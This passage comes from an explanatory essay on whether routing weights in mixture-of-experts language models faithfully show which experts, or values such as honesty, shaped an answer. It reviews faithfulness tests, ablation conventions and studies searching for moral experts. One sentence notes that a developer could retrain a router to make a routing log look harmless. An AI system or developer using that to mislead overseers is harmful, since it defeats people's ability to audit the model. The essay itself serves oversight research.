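This is good advice for routing logs too, but the alternatives have their own problems. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, cites a study by Neely and colleagues that found little correlation among a range of importance measures. Poor agreement with one of them therefore doesn't by itself show that attention is unfaithful. Bastings and Filippova also warn that a text with a word deleted may be unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because the input is strange rather than because the word was important.

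*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that deals with this problem. Importance scores are faithful if they predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if training prepared the model for the states those interventions produce. By this standard, switching off an expert is a fair test only if the model learned to run with experts missing. Most of the attention experiments would fail this requirement.

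The task also matters. Bastings and Filippova point out that translation systems get much worse with uniform attention, while text classifiers hardly suffer, so results from classifiers may not apply to models that rely more on attention. In 2023, Chaszczewicz described the debate as still open. Even so, both sides' experiments support the conclusion that a developer has to show that the weights are faithful for a particular model and task.

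### What carries over to routing weights

Like an attention weight, a routing weight multiplies a vector whose length and direction the log doesn't record. Routing weights also share the problem of mixing, because attention has usually added information from earlier tokens to a token's vector by the time the token reaches a router. For example, a router may send the word "plan" to an expert for bad news because of something several sentences earlier.

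Routing is more informative than attention in one respect. Softmax attention gives every token at least a tiny weight, and Serrano and Smith found that decisions often depended on many small weights together. With top-k routing, a skipped expert contributes nothing, but only at that layer and for that token. The same expert may have processed an earlier token, and attention in a later layer can pass the result to the current one, much as the BiLSTM passed on gender information despite an attention weight of zero.

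Routing weights are also harder to interpret. Attention weights in the simple classifiers apply to positions in a text, and anyone can read the word at each position. Routing weights apply to experts, which are functions, and all the selected experts at a layer receive the same vector, so the weights don't show which part of the prompt mattered. A reader also needs separate evidence about what each expert does.

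### Running the old tests on a router

**Comparison with importance measures.** A researcher first needs a score S for the feature of interest, such as the log-probability of a blunt answer minus that of a gentle one. The importance of expert i at one layer and token is then roughly

importance of i = g_i(x) E_i(x) · ∇S

where ∇S is the gradient of S with respect to the layer's output. This estimates how much S would fall without the expert's contribution. Unlike the weighted length, it takes direction into account, so it can be negative for an expert that made the answer gentler. The researcher can then check whether experts with larger weights have larger effects. With eight selected experts, as in OLMoE, there are only 28 pairs to compare, so the test needs many tokens.

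The most direct removal test sets an expert's output to zero and reruns the rest of the model. The tester must then choose whether to leave the other weights alone, rescale them as Serrano and Smith did, or let the next-ranked expert replace the removed one. These choices can give different results, because the last one also measures the replacement's effect. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) extends the attention critique to routers with a removal test of this kind.

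To test whether the sizes of the weights matter, a researcher can keep the selected experts but give them uniform weights, each equal to their average. In the earlier example with four experts, the weights 0.64 and 0.24 would both become 0.44. If the answers hardly change, the logged weights add little to the list of selected experts. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their uniform model from the start, which is a fairer test because the rest of the model can adapt. That takes a lot of compute for a large language model but is practical for a few small adapters.

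**Alternative weights.** This test works differently at an MoE layer because the output is a vector of thousands of numbers. Changing the weights on the same experts always changes the layer's output, unless one selected expert's output is an exact combination of the others'. The change can be small if the experts do similar things, and Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, warn that even experts with assigned roles can learn overlapping representations. The difference may also have no effect on later layers, so the tester should compare finished responses.

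In a reward model, it is easy to find different weights that give exactly the same total. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for honesty, 0.3 for kindness and 0.6 for caution. Weights of 0.5 each on honesty and kindness give a total of 0.6, and so does putting all the weight on caution. The gate's actual weights still correctly describe how the model reached 0.6. Wiegreffe and Pinter were right that the real weights aren't unfaithful just because other weights could give the same result.

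A researcher could build a diagnostic model by training a new set of very simple experts that must use the logged weights. If these experts did better with the logged weights than with uniform ones, the router's way of dividing up the inputs would be useful. The test wouldn't show what the original experts did with their share of the inputs.

Words stay the same from one model to another, but expert 12 in one training run may do the job of expert 40 in the next. Renumbering a model's experts would make its routing log look completely different without changing any of its answers. Researchers therefore have to match experts by what they do before comparing runs, unless the developer gave each one a fixed role.

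Adversarial training can avoid this problem by keeping the experts fixed and training only a new router to reproduce the original answers with different experts or weights. If the model gives the same blunt verdict on the business plan when the new router favours the "kindness" module, it is hard to credit the bluntness to the "honesty" module. A developer could use the same method to make a routing log look harmless.

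## What can a routing weight show, given how a layer is computed?

The formula for an MoE layer limits what a routing weight can show, regardless of experimental results. An expert's contribution is its routing weight multiplied by its output, so the weight alone doesn't determine the contribution.

### Weight and contribution

Suppose that the choice between a blunt and a soft answer about the business plan depends only on what two experts add at one layer. The honesty expert has a weight of 0.8, and its output favours the blunt answer by 0.1. The kindness expert has a weight of 0.2, and its output favours the soft answer by 1.0. Counting bluntness as positive, the total is

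0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−1.0) = 0.08 − 0.20 = −0.12

The soft answer wins, although honesty has 80% of the weight. The log accurately records that honesty's weight was four times kindness's, but not how strong each output was. Kindness wins if its output is more than four times as strong as honesty's, and here it was ten times as strong.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured how much weights and contributions differ in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects eight of 128 experts at each layer. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer's output and divided the activation of each feature among the eight experts:

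activation of feature j = Σ g_i(x) (w_j · E_i(x)) + b_j

Here w_j is the direction the autoencoder uses to detect feature j, and b_j is a constant. The division is exact because the layer's output is a weighted sum. At layer 30, the largest of the eight weights averaged 0.231 and the smallest 0.074. The largest share of a feature's activation averaged 0.512 and the smallest 0.005.

These averages don't show how often the expert with the highest weight also contributed the most, because Zhuo and colleagues ranked weights and shares separately. Ranking also explains some of the gap, because if you multiply eight fairly similar weights by eight outputs of varying strength, the largest product will usually stand out. They also counted only positive contributions, so when an expert suppresses a feature, that adds nothing to its share.

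A correction that needs less computation is the weighted length, which Kobayashi and colleagues proposed for attention. It multiplies each weight by the length of the vector being weighted. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) uses it to choose which experts to keep. The weighted length gives only an upper bound on how far an expert can push the layer's output in any direction, including towards bluntness.

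### Identical models with different contributions

Even the full product doesn't always settle how much an expert contributed. Take a layer that has a shared expert and whose routing weights add up to 1. Choose any function f(x), add it to every routed expert, and subtract it from the shared expert. The output becomes

Σ g_i (E_i + f) + (E_shared − f) = Σ g_i E_i + E_shared + f (Σ g_i − 1)

The last term is zero, so the layer gives the same output as before for every input. The router hasn't changed either, so the routing log is the same. But each routed expert's contribution has changed by g_i f.

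In the business-plan example, suppose there is also a shared expert that has no effect on the choice. Call this model A. To get model B, shift the effect of each routed expert by −0.5 and that of the shared expert by +0.5:

| Expert | Weight | Effect in A | Contribution in A | Effect in B | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.08 | −0.4 | −0.32 |
| Kindness | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.20 | −1.5 | −0.30 |
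| Shared | none | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.50 |
| Total | | | −0.12 | | −0.12 |

Honesty now seems to favour the soft answer. Nobody could distinguish A from B by their answers, and they predict text equally well. Training might still produce a model closer to one of them, for instance because it penalises large parameters, but that has nothing to do with which expert deserves credit for an answer.

Shared experts can also account for much of what a model does. In the models studied in *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), they dominated the output of their layers. Developers add shared experts to capture information useful for many kinds of input. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that this makes learning more efficient when the common information suits the shared expert better than the routed ones. Honesty matters for most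 subjects, so it could easily end up in the shared experts.

In both A and B, honesty's effect is 1.1 higher than kindness's, so moving 0.1 of the weight from kindness to honesty makes the result 0.11 blunter. Both models give the blunt answer once honesty's weight exceeds about 0.91. The claim that shifting weight from kindness to honesty would have made the answer blunter therefore describes the model's behaviour, but the claim that "honesty contributed 0.08" partly describes how the computation happens to be split between experts.

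Statisticians have a similar problem with models that add several terms together. *Mixture of Experts Distributional Regression* (2022) points out that a constant can move from one term to another without changing the prediction, and fixes this by requiring some of the terms to sum to zero. For an MoE layer, we could measure each expert against the unweighted average of the selected experts. Honesty then contributes 0.8 × 0.55 = +0.44 and kindness 0.2 × (−0.55) = −0.11 in both models, and the remaining −0.45 belongs to the baseline. If we use a weighted average instead, the contributions become +0.18 and −0.18. Either convention makes the contributions the same in both models, but their values depend on which one we choose.

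### When the ambiguity arises

The argument holds only if the selected weights have a constant sum, which doesn't have to be 1. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a design in which the weights of four selected experts always add up to 4, so the shared expert would have to subtract 4f. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 and IBM's Granite models rescale the selected weights to add up to 1. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2 don't, so their weights have a smaller sum that varies between tokens. To hide the shift in DeepSeek-V2, the shared experts would have to subtract f times this varying sum, which is harder to represent.

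The experts must also be able to represent the added function. For a constant shift like the one in the example, each expert only needs an adjustable constant in its output. A more complicated function might need extra neurons.

Finally, the shift above leaves the output unchanged only if another part of the model compensates for it. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, proved that if two layers without shared experts give the same output for every input, they have the same experts, possibly in a different order. For top-k routing, the result covers designs that select at least two experts, and it determines each expert's behavior only on inputs for which the router selects that expert. It also assumes that the experts and the router's vectors are sufficiently distinct. Qwen3-30B-A3B has no shared expert, so the shift isn't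 possible within one of its layers. The theorem doesn't rule out a change in one layer that a later layer undoes.

Adapters trained for named values may have the same problem. The original network runs on every token, so it can serve as the shared expert. If the adapters' routing weights add up to 1, a developer could add the same function to the "honesty" and "kindness" adapters and subtract it from the original network without changing the system's behavior.

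Even where the ambiguity doesn't arise, an expert's contribution is still measured against an expert that outputs zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of methods for dividing a prediction among its inputs, warns that zero is a common default baseline but often a bad one, because it may be unlike anything in the model's training.

### What this means for ablation

Removing an expert and observing what changes doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the test can lead to opposite conclusions about honesty in two models with identical behaviour. Suppose a tester sets honesty's output to zero and leaves everything else alone. In model A, the result goes from −0.12 to −0.20, so honesty seems to have made the answer slightly blunter. In model B, it goes from −0.12 to −0.30 + 0.50 = +0.20, and the model now gives the blunt answer, so honesty seems to have made the answer less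 blunt.

If the tester removes honesty and rescales kindness's weight to 1, the result is −1.0 in model A and −1.5 + 0.5 = −1.0 in model B. The results match because the weights add up to 1 again, so f cancels out.

The models also agree if another expert takes the removed one's place, as long as the new weights add up to 1. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) uses this method on Command A+, blocking the chosen experts before the router makes its selection so that the next-ranked experts run. Engmann and colleagues instead set the expert's output to zero and leave any shared experts alone, which is the kind of test that separates A from B. However, two of their three models, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, don't rescale their weights, so the simple shift doesn't apply to them.

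Rescaling is not a safe default for every model. Cheng and colleagues disabled half of the experts in each of several models and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. With the same experts disabled, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's perplexity rose from 9.00 to 17.21 when the surviving experts kept their original weights, and to 258,621.64 when those weights were rescaled to add up to 1. If the surviving weights add up to 0.3, rescaling more than triples the experts' combined output relative to the rest of the residual stream, and this happens at layer after layer. Someone who saw only the rescaled result might wrongly conclude that the disabled experts were indispensable.

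Qwen3 rescales its routing weights in training, and rescaling them after an ablation made little difference. Perplexity rose from 8.01 to 11.23 without rescaling and to 11.54 with it. So a tester should rescale only if the model was trained that way. The simple shift requires weights with a constant sum, and restoring that sum after an ablation follows the model's own rule.

In the example, the rescaled test removes honesty and also multiplies kindness's weight by five. Even when this test is appropriate, it therefore shows what the model would have done if kindness had handled the token alone, not how much honesty contributed.

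### What training teaches the router

Developers don't train routers to show which experts mattered. Veselý and Jitaru (2026) write in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* that a router has no target weights to learn from, and they judge it by the resulting predictions. On two image tasks and two tabular tasks, small models with a learned router predicted better than models that gave every expert equal weight. But a router can improve predictions without its weights matching the experts' contributions.

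Load balancing also affects the router's scores. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, give the standard penalty, which developers multiply by a small constant and add to the prediction loss:

balance loss = N Σ u_i P_i

N is the number of experts. For a batch of tokens, u_i is the fraction of all selections that went to expert i, and P_i is the average weight that softmax gives expert i before the router drops any experts. With four experts used equally, the loss is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If every token goes to one expert with a weight of 1, the loss is 4. Training reduces this loss by lowering the scores of heavily used experts. If many prompts in a batch ask for frank opinions, the loss can therefore lower the honesty expert's score on those prompts.

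Ahrac and colleagues trained two models of about a billion parameters from the same starting point to test how balancing affects the router. One used the balancing penalty. The other added an adjustable bias to each expert's score, raising it for underused experts and lowering it for busy ones. At the three layers they examined, the router's vectors for different experts had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 to 0.63 with the penalty and 0.13 to 0.32 with the bias. They attribute the higher similarity to the penalty, which affects every expert's vector for every token, even if the router didn't select that expert. When the vectors are more similar, the scores are less informative about how the experts differ. The first model also had a second penalty on the router's scores, so the balancing penalty may not explain the whole difference.

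With the bias method, the bias in these experiments influenced which experts ran but not the weights they received. Suppose the honesty expert scores 1.0 and another expert scores 0.9, and there is room for only one. If the other expert has been underused and gets a bias of 0.2, it moves ahead and runs instead. The log shows that it ran, but not that the bias was the reason.

Balanced use doesn't make experts specialised. A router that assigned tokens at random would use all experts equally, but its choices would be unrelated to the text. In *Routing in Gradient Space*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small adapters on mixtures of text-classification tasks and measured each expert's specialisation by how much of its training signal came from a single task. In that setting, load-balancing penalties evened out the use of the experts but changed their specialisation little.

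There is good evidence that router scores carry information about the experts. During training, a token changes the router's vector for a selected expert and the expert's own input parameters along the same direction, so the two come to respond to similar tokens. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, Ahrac and colleagues found that higher router scores went with stronger responses in the first step of the expert's computation. They also removed the router's direction from the input to OLMoE's selected experts while keeping the selection and weights fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, this harmed prediction 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical comparison direction. A high score is therefore some evidence that the expert responds strongly to the token, but we can't tell from the strength of that first response whether the expert's output makes an answer blunter or gentler.

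### What a linear router can capture

A mathematical result from 2026 suggests another reason why scores may not match what experts do. Nair, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Score the Update, Not the Token*, define an expert's usefulness for a token as the amount by which adding a little of its output would reduce the model's prediction error. If v is the expert's output and δ is the direction in which the layer's output should move to reduce the error, then

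usefulness = δ · v

The router must choose experts before either vector is available. Nair and colleagues analyze how well it can choose using a linear-response model, in which δ is a linear function of the token's vector x plus unpredictable noise. Their experts are small adapters whose outputs are also linear in x. An expert's usefulness is the product of its output and δ, so on average it is quadratic in x, but an ordinary router's scores are linear in x.

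To see why this matters, imagine that a token is a single number x and an expert's usefulness is x². If the tokens average zero, the expert is equally useful at 2 and −2, but any linear score that goes up towards one goes down towards the other. If the tokens average 10 and range from 8 to 12, usefulness rises steadily from 64 to 144, and a linear score tracks it well. More generally, write a token as the average μ plus a deviation ε. Expected usefulness then has three parts:

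μᵀSμ + 2μᵀSε + εᵀSε

The matrix S depends on the expert and on how δ responds to the token. The expert's usefulness has three parts. The first is the same for all tokens. The second depends on the token through the tokens' mean, and a linear router can capture it, but it can't capture the third. When the tokens average zero, the second part vanishes and the router's scores are uncorrelated with usefulness.

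If tokens vary equally in all directions, the share of the variation in usefulness that a linear router can explain is about

2κ / (1 + 2κ)

where κ is the squared length of the mean divided by the total variance of the tokens. The share is one third when κ is 0.25 and two thirds when κ is 1. Real token vectors have means well away from zero, which is why linear routers work at all.

The theorem assumes normally distributed tokens, and it limits what a router could represent but doesn't predict what training will produce. In a deep network, earlier layers might also compute something quadratic and add it to the residual stream, where a linear router could use it. But experiments on a trained model support the same conclusion. Nair and colleagues added 32 combinations of adapter parts to Llama-3.1-8B and measured how useful each was for each token. A linear router's scores had a rank correlation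 of only 0.22 with usefulness, compared with 0.61 for a router designed to estimate the effect of each adapter's output. The linear router's choices still achieved 41% of the estimated gain from the best possible selection, while the other router's achieved 78%.

Usefulness here means how much an expert helps predict the training text. An expert could be very useful for getting the plan's figures right and have no effect on how bluntly the model delivers the verdict. So even a router that ranked experts perfectly by usefulness wouldn't be ranking them by their influence on bluntness.

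### What the formula guarantees

The formula guarantees that a skipped expert's output has no direct effect on that token at that layer. This holds in both model A and model B, because adding f to an expert that doesn't run changes nothing.

An overseer can extend this to a whole answer. If a complete log shows that the router never selected a particular expert for any token of the prompt or the answer, that expert did not affect the answer. The log must cover hidden instructions from the developer and any text the model processed earlier and reused. The router must also skip unselected experts entirely. Some systems blend all their value modules for every prompt, so even a module with a weight of 0.01 has some effect.

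The guarantee covers a skipped expert's output but not its router score. In OLMoE, softmax runs over all the experts' scores before the router drops any experts, so a skipped expert's score still affects the weights of the others. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the first two experts ran with weights of 0.64 and 0.24. If the third expert had scored 0.9, it still wouldn't have run, but the first two experts' weights would have fallen to 0.57 and 0.21.

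Honesty may have shaped a response even without an expert labelled "honesty", because the model may handle honesty in attention, in a shared expert, or in a routed expert that nobody has labelled.

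## Do experts in ordinary language models correspond to values?

Developers of ordinary MoE models don't assign experts to values, so an honesty expert could exist only if training happened to produce one. Researchers have found experts that handle chemical suffixes, legal citations and closing brackets, but a search of OLMoE for experts that specialise in moral content found none.

### A search for moral experts

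Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Output Dilution*, did this search with 240 pairs of sentences, each made up of a moral sentence and a neutral one with a similar structure and topic. In one pair, the moral sentence is about somebody offering shelter to a person stranded in a storm, and the neutral one is about somebody offering directions to a person lost in a new city. In another, an employee reports her company's illegal dumping in the moral sentence and its quarterly earnings in the neutral one. The pairs cover care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, the six concerns that psychology's Moral Foundations Theory treats as the basis of people's moral judgements.

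For each sentence and layer, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the token vectors and ran the average through all 64 experts, including those the router would have skipped. Reblitz-Richardson then used 192 of the pairs to train a separate probe on each expert's output to tell moral sentences from neutral ones. Each probe then classified the 96 sentences in the other 48 pairs, where guessing would get 50% right. With 64 experts in each of 16 layers, this took 1,024 probes.

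Of the 1,024 probes of OLMoE's experts, 1,020 got more than 75% right, and the other four got 72% to 75%. If OLMoE had only a few moral experts, their probes should have done well and the rest little better than guessing. At layer 14, where the probes did best, the average was 93% and the lowest score was 84%. The scores at that layer had a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points, about the size of the sampling error for a test with 96 sentences.

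The study also reports a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. For the experts' accuracy it was between 0.016 and 0.023, depending on the layer. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that strong specialisation would give a value above 0.20, but accuracy scores can't produce such a value when guessing already gives 50%. If five experts scored 100% and the other 59 scored 50%, the Gini coefficient would be only 0.07. The lowest scores are therefore better evidence than the Gini coefficient that the moral information isn't confined to a small group of experts.

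The router also treated moral and neutral sentences similarly. The largest difference in an expert's average routing probability was 1.8%, for expert 37 at layer 12. Reblitz-Richardson calls this negligible, but if it means 1.8 percentage points, the difference is larger than the average probability across the 64 experts, which is 1.56%. An appendix instead describes the figure as a difference in raw router scores, which would make the difference in probability much smaller. Selection frequencies are better evidence of this similarity, since how often the router selected each expert differed by less than 0.5% between moral and neutral sentences at every layer.

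To check whether specialisation appeared during training and then faded, Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test on 11 of the intermediate versions published by OLMoE's developers, from 20 billion to about 5 trillion tokens of training. At the best layer, the average accuracy was already 92% in the first version and 94% in the last, and the Gini coefficient never exceeded 0.018. On average, fewer than one of the five highest-scoring experts kept its place from one version to the next, and never more than two did. Labelling one of them the "most moral expert" at any of these points would therefore have described little more than noise.

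### What the search could have missed

High probe scores for every expert show that no expert has exclusive access to moral information, but they don't show how much each expert uses it. All 64 experts at a layer received the same vector, and if a probe could already have read the moral content from that vector, most transformations would leave it readable. Even an expert with random parameters might score as well. Reblitz-Richardson didn't test any, but Liga and colleagues found that ten random attention heads carried as much information about the relevant standard as ten heads that affected the verdict.

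Averaging the tokens may also have hidden a pattern, because the real router chooses experts for each token. If only the word "dumping" went to a special expert, the average over the whole sentence would barely show it.

The results come from one small base model, meaning a model trained only to predict text. Developers usually train a chatbot further to be honest and avoid harm, and experts could specialise at that stage. The contrast between moral and neutral sentences is also the wrong one for the business-plan case. Honesty isn't one of the six concerns, and because honesty and kindness are both moral, this test couldn't detect a router that sent one to expert 12 and the other to expert 40.

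In the same study, Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much each layer's feed-forward output varied between texts. It varied 74 times less in OLMoE than in a dense model of similar size from the same developer. The two models also differ in their training data, and this measurement used averaged tokens too. But if the experts at a layer add so little to the residual stream, much of the moral information there may have come from attention or earlier layers.

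### How values can differ but take the same route

A follow-up study, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), did compare moral concerns with one another, training a separate probe for each of the six. Each probe tests for its concern along one direction in the model's activations, so the angle between two directions shows how far the model represents the two concerns separately. A cosine similarity near 1 would mean the model had only one general signal for "moral", and 0 would mean the two directions had nothing in common.

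In OLMoE, the average similarity between the directions for the six moral concerns was between 0.22 and 0.29, depending on the layer, and it was almost the same in a comparable dense model. The six concerns are therefore distinct but related. In the dense model, directions for six non-moral properties, such as tense and topic, had an average similarity of only 0.01. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open the possibility that the moral directions share emotional charge rather than morality.

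A model can distinguish care from loyalty and still send both to the same experts, because a router uses only part of the information in a token's vector. In OLMoE, the router reduces the vector's 2,048 numbers to 64 scores. Any difference that doesn't change those scores has no effect on the routing.

For example, suppose a token's vector has two numbers. The first represents the subject, and the second represents whether the user wants frankness or encouragement. A request for a frank opinion on a business plan is (3, 1), and a request for encouragement about the same plan is (3, −1). The router's vectors are (1, 0) for expert A and (0.2, 0) for expert B, so the scores are 3 and 0.6 for both requests. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.92 and 0.08, so the routing log is identical for both. Expert A can still produce different outputs for the two requests, for instance by doubling the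 second number to 2 or −2, and later layers can use the result to make the answer blunt or gentle.

Real routers probably respond to moral differences somewhat, but they may respond much more to other differences. When Reblitz-Richardson used an algorithm to group moral sentences by the overall similarity of their activations in a larger dense model, the groups hardly matched the six concerns. The best match scored 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A router that responds to the largest differences between tokens would mostly separate the sentences by something other than these concerns.

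The follow-up also looked at dilemmas, which are closer to the business-plan case. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more pain, so care conflicts with authority. A probe for each type of dilemma gave a direction for that conflict. In OLMoE, the directions for the two conflicting concerns accounted for only about 12% of this direction, compared with 4.5% for two unrelated concerns. In the dense model, the two concerns contributed almost equally to that small part. So the model's representation of a conflict wasn't mainly a mixture of two values, and the proportions didn't indicate which value would win. A log entry with 0.8 for honesty and 0.2 for kindness would make the conflict look much simpler than these results suggest.

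Reblitz-Richardson notes that the directions alone don't establish that the model uses this information when it writes.

### Experts with narrow jobs

Experts may divide the work by task rather than by value. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that most experts specialize in narrow tasks and that one sentence is enough to describe each of these experts.

To label an expert, they first found the 20 passages in which its weighted length (its routing weight times the length of its output) reached the highest peaks. A language model then wrote a one-sentence label, based on these passages and on the words that the expert's output made more likely. Herbst and colleagues labelled every expert in 14 layers across three models. Some of the roles they describe:

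| Model, layer and expert | Role |
|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Completes chemical and biological terms, such as those ending in "-amine" |
| OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Continues patent and legal citations |
| ERNIE-4.5, layer 15, expert 0 | Continues phrases after words like "and" and "or" |
| OLMoE, layer 14, expert 59 | Expands abbreviations from the rules of role-playing games |
| OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language |
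| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44, expert 12 | Continues lists of Iranian provinces, counties and districts |

The legal expert comes closest to covering a broad subject, and none of the roles is a value.

A second language model tested each label by using it to separate 10 passages in which the expert was active from 10 in which other experts were. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8. Herbst and colleagues also wrote new sentences based on the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. For "the elephant in the room", one expert was expected to run on "the" and make "room" more likely. In most of these tests, the labelled expert was among the eight largest contributors to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, it didn't run at all in 80% of cases.

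The second result is good evidence that the labels predict when an expert runs. The first is weaker than it sounds because OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so any expert that runs and favours the expected word even slightly is automatically among the top eight. Herbst and colleagues call the evidence causal, but they estimated the contributions from ordinary runs without removing or changing an expert.

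### One job or many?

*RouterInterp* proposes that a typical expert serves a collection of unrelated purposes. To test this, the researchers took the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would select each expert, then sorted features by meaning into about 50 groups. An expert's 20 features should all fall into the same group if it had one subject, or spread over about 16.6 groups if the features were unrelated.

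The average was 11.3 groups for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, at one layer of each model. One expert responded to certain commands in the C programming language and also to herbs and spices. An expert's features are therefore more closely related than a random collection, but they usually span more than one subject. Expecting exactly one group is a strict standard, though, because 50 groups may be enough to split a subject like medicine into several.

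*RouterInterp* gives two reasons why training might produce such mixtures. Program code and recipes rarely occur together, so one expert can handle both with the same neurons and the two jobs seldom interfere. Load balancing could also produce mixtures, because it discourages routing all the medical text in a batch to one expert.

The two studies also disagree about how good the labels are. *RouterInterp* tested several kinds of label, including ones made by the method of Herbst and colleagues, on 15 passages in which an expert ran and 85 in which it didn't. The average F1 scores were:

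| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the expert most often receives | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Label from the expert's strongest contributions | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Label from many separate features | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Always predicting that the expert runs | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The labels based on the strongest contributions did far worse here than in the original study, partly because that study's test was easier. It used 10 positive and 10 negative passages, so always predicting that the expert runs would give an F1 score of 0.67. The positive passages were also ones in which the expert contributed unusually strongly, and the scoring model accepted looser matches. On ordinary text, 19% of the labels for OLMoE's experts were so narrow that they scored zero.

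Even the best labels were unreliable. For gpt-oss-20b, label-based predictions that an expert would run in a passage were right only 47% of the time, and they covered 64% of the passages in which the expert did run.

Both accounts can be partly right. An expert may have many smaller functions and one conspicuous function that dominates the passages where it contributes most. But a routing log covers every token, so an overseer needs a label that also describes what the expert does where it contributes less. The test in *RouterInterp* is more relevant for this purpose, and it doesn't support Herbst and colleagues' conclusion that MoE models are inherently interpretable at the level of experts.

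Other researchers have found experts that run more often on a particular language, and small groups of experts whose removal switches a model's refusals on or off. *RouterInterp* argues that such findings show an expert takes part in a task, but not that it does nothing else. An expert that often runs on Spanish text may still run mostly on other text. The same would apply to an expert that often runs when a user asks for a frank opinion.

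### What makes the router choose the same experts?

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain specialisation by the geometry of the token vectors. If h₁ and h₂ are the vectors of two tokens and P is the router's matrix, then

‖P h₁ − P h₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖h₁ − h₂‖

Here ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector. The closer two token vectors are, the less their router scores can differ. Wang and colleagues proved a tighter version that concentrates on the directions in which a model's vectors vary most, and checked it on five models. Tokens with similar vectors had similar scores, as the inequality requires, but tokens with very different vectors sometimes did too, which makes it hard to infer what a token was about from its experts. Because top-k routing has a sharp cutoff, a tiny difference in scores can still change which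 expert runs if two experts are nearly tied.

On this account, an honesty expert could exist only if tokens for which honesty matters had similar vectors in the directions the router uses. But vectors can be similar for reasons that people wouldn't expect. Wang and colleagues took solutions to 30 competition maths questions, written by 60 models, and compared which experts the solutions activated. Solutions to the same question by different models overlapped by about 60% in their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different questions by the same model. If the same is true of advice, two equally honest verdicts on a business plan could have quite different routing logs just because their writing styles differ.

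The routing can also change once a model starts to answer. Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini, an MoE chatbot, pairs of requests that differed in subject, style or language. The model used nearly the same experts to process both requests in a pair. During the answers, the overlap stayed high for some pairs and dropped sharply for others, with no indication in the prompts of which would happen. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated the same experts until the model began its answer. A label based on how the router handles prompts may therefore fail for the tokens of the answer, which are the ones an overseer wants to explain.

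Some routing follows meaning. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, tested six models with pairs of sentences that share a word. The word "carry", for example, means different things when a person carries camping gear and when sound carries over water. They asked each model to define the word in context and recorded which experts ran on it. In a second experiment, they replaced one word in a sentence, such as "glorious", with either "splendid", which means nearly the same, or "notable", which doesn't.

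The two sets of experts overlapped significantly more in all six models when the meaning stayed the same. But the average differences were small, at roughly 0.06 or less on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap. In DeepSeek-R1, which selects eight of 256 experts per layer, a difference of 0.06 corresponds to about half an expert. Earlier studies had found that routing depended mainly on the token itself, and this result adds only a modest effect of meaning.

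Olson and colleagues also noticed that when DeepSeek-R1 was reasoning through a science task, tokens that expressed doubt or double-checking, such as "Wait" and "probably", mostly went to a small group of experts. Admitting uncertainty is part of honesty, so this is perhaps the closest these studies come to finding an honesty expert. But the observation was informal, and the experts may simply respond to hedging words.

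Perhaps a value corresponds to a combination of experts. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) examined the sequences of experts that tokens pass through from layer to layer. Some sequences mostly handled punctuation, and others handled people's names, expressions of time, or verbs such as "said" and "explained", which are also categories of words rather than values.

Smaller experts can have clearer themes. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a model whose experts are so simple that each can only add more or less of one fixed vector. About 15% of them had a single theme, such as geography, finance or emotion. But even an expert for emotional words wouldn't correspond to kindness, since insults also contain emotional words.

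### What would "the honesty expert" have to survive?

Load balancing makes it hard to justify labeling an expert with a value. OLMoE uses eight of 64 experts for each token, so the average expert runs on 12.5% of all tokens. Suppose honesty matters for 2% of tokens and an expert with this average load runs on 90% of those. Those tokens are 1.8% of the total, or about 14% of the tokens the expert runs on. If we took each appearance of this expert in the log as a sign that honesty mattered, we would be wrong about six times out of seven, even though the expert runs on most of the tokens where honesty matters.

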